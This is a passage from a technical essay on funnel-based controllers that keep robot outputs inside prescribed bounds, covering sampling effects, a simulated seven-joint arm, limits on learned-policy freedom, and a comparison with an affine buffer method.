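So the theorem doesn't apply to the cart-pole, although the other structural conditions hold near the upright position. On an endless, frictionless track, the guarantee for the angle would probably still hold, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity. But a real track has ends, and the controller, which measures only the pole, does nothing to keep the cart from reaching them.

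Berger (2019), in *Tracking with prescribed performance for linear non-minimum phase systems*, calls unstable internal dynamics a main obstacle for feedback controllers. He overcomes this obstacle for linear plants by controlling an auxiliary output, and *Output tracking for a non-minimum phase robotic manipulator* (2020) tries the same idea on a nonlinear arm.

### What sampling takes away

The theorem assumes that the input follows the state continuously. In the earlier double-integrator example, with the robot at 0.5 metres and 0.3 m/s and λ = 1, suppose the controller holds its input of −29 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The robot ends up moving backwards at 2.6 m/s, with e₂ = −2.2, which is outside the certified set. There the formula has the wrong sign, so the controller accelerates the robot further backwards, and the robot leaves the far side of the band about half a second later.

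*Learning-based Funnel-MPC for output-constrained nonlinear systems* (2019) tested this on a simulated mass mounted on a car. When the input was held for 1/300 of a time unit, the error left its band. Holding it for 1/500 kept the error inside, but the range of inputs was much larger than in continuous time. In a version with r = 3, holding the input for 1/700 kept the error inside the band, but the input oscillated. Good behaviour returned only when the hold time was reduced to 1/1200.

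The maximum sampling step depends on the plant. Dennstädt derives explicit bounds on the sampling rate, and the control law of the sampled controller in *Safe data-driven reference tracking with prescribed performance* (2023) includes an upper bound on the plant's dynamics. Proving guarantees for a digital controller therefore requires numerical bounds on the plant's dynamics, which the continuous-time theorem does not need.

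### The seven-joint arm

Lanza and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints and seven motors. The relative degree is again 2. The arm had to follow a smooth path between two poses while keeping the length of the joint error vector to at most 0.01 radians, about 0.6°. The half-width for velocities was 1 rad/s, and λ could range from 0.01 to 100.

They also gave the controller a secondary goal, a desired torque with oscillations of the kind that can help to identify an arm's unknown parameters. Every 5 milliseconds, the controller chose the λ that brought the torque closest to the desired one. The solution is a single formula. If d is the safe torque for λ = 1 and u_des the desired torque,

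λ = (d·u_des) / ‖d‖²,

cut off at the ends of the permitted range. Holding λ constant for 5 milliseconds doesn't affect the proof, provided the controller keeps updating the error in between.

The arm stayed within its band, and the torque closely followed the desired oscillations whenever the arm was far from the edge. This result comes from one simulated movement, and Lanza and colleagues report no test with sensor noise or torque limits. It shows that the formula works on a realistic arm without using the arm's equations, but gives little information about how large a motor the method needs.

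The 2025 paper used the same freedom on a simulated boat with r = 1. Choosing the gain at each moment reduced the mean squared distance to the desired input by 84% compared with a funnel controller of fixed gain.

### How much freedom a learned policy keeps

A neural policy can replace the desired torque. It can propose any input, and the controller applies the nearest safe one. Because the theorem covers every continuous choice of λ within the range, it also holds for an untrained network, so the controller protects the plant during training.

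The drawback is that the policy controls only one number. With seven motors, the input space has seven dimensions, but the safe inputs lie on a line segment that points opposite to e_r. If the policy proposes a torque perpendicular to that segment, the controller ignores the proposal and applies the weakest safe torque. With one motor, the policy chooses how hard to push but not the direction. For example, the robot at rest 0.5 metres from the reference may not accelerate towards the edge, even gently.

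At e_r = 0, the only safe input is zero for any λ. An arm holding itself up against gravity therefore can't rest exactly on its reference, and sags until e₂ is large enough to produce the torque it needs. These restrictions make the method a poor fit for a policy that has to explore a wide region, but a better fit for small adjustments around a planned path.

These restrictions go beyond what safety requires, because the set contains only those inputs that are safe for every plant in the class. Bold, Lanza and Worthmann (2025), in *Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control*, leave the policy more room. They add the two inputs together:

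u = (learned input) + a · (funnel input).

The factor a is zero while ‖e₂‖ is below a threshold, and otherwise equals the amount by which ‖e₂‖ exceeds that threshold. After the error returns below the threshold, the funnel input stays on for a short time to avoid rapid switching.

With a threshold of 0.75, the robot at rest at 0.5 metres has e₂ = 0.67, so the policy's action is unrestricted. At 0.3 m/s, e₂ is 0.97. If the policy outputs +1 m/s², the funnel part contributes −3.2 m/s² and the robot brakes at 2.2 m/s².

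Their theorem for r = 2 requires only that the learned input have some bound, which need not be known, so any continuous neural policy on a bounded set of states qualifies. They only sketch the proof. They designed the scheme for predictive controllers that learn a model while running. The control input is still unlimited, and the controller still needs continuous measurements.

### Compared with the affine buffer

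| | Affine buffer | Funnel-based barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | One affine limit | A maximum distance between the outputs and a reference |
| How the input acts | In any way, if ε is small enough | Linearly, in a known direction |
| Inputs | Any number | As many as there are outputs |
| Numbers needed beforehand | ε, and the plant's response at each vertex | None in continuous time |
| Input limits | Tested at the vertices | Not allowed |
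| Other states | Must stay in chosen ranges, or the guarantee ends | Must stay bounded whenever the outputs and their derivatives do |
| Safety during training | None | Yes, under the same assumptions |

For a seven-joint arm under torque control, a buffer around one joint's limit can have thousands of vertices, and ε has to hold over all 14 state components. The funnel method needs neither a buffer nor ε, and it keeps all seven joints near their references at once. But the whole arm must then stay close to a path, whereas the buffer restricts the policy only near the joint limit.

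Neither method keeps the cart on its track. The theorem of Bouvier and colleagues still applies to the pole until the cart leaves the range chosen for it. The funnel theorem guarantees safety for all time, so it has to exclude such plants.

The methods differ most clearly when actuators are weak. The vertex check shows before the first run whether a vehicle's brakes are strong enough for the chosen entry speed. The funnel conditions can't show this, because vehicles with weak and strong brakes satisfy the same structural assumptions. The designer learns that the brakes are too weak when the controller commands more braking than they can provide.
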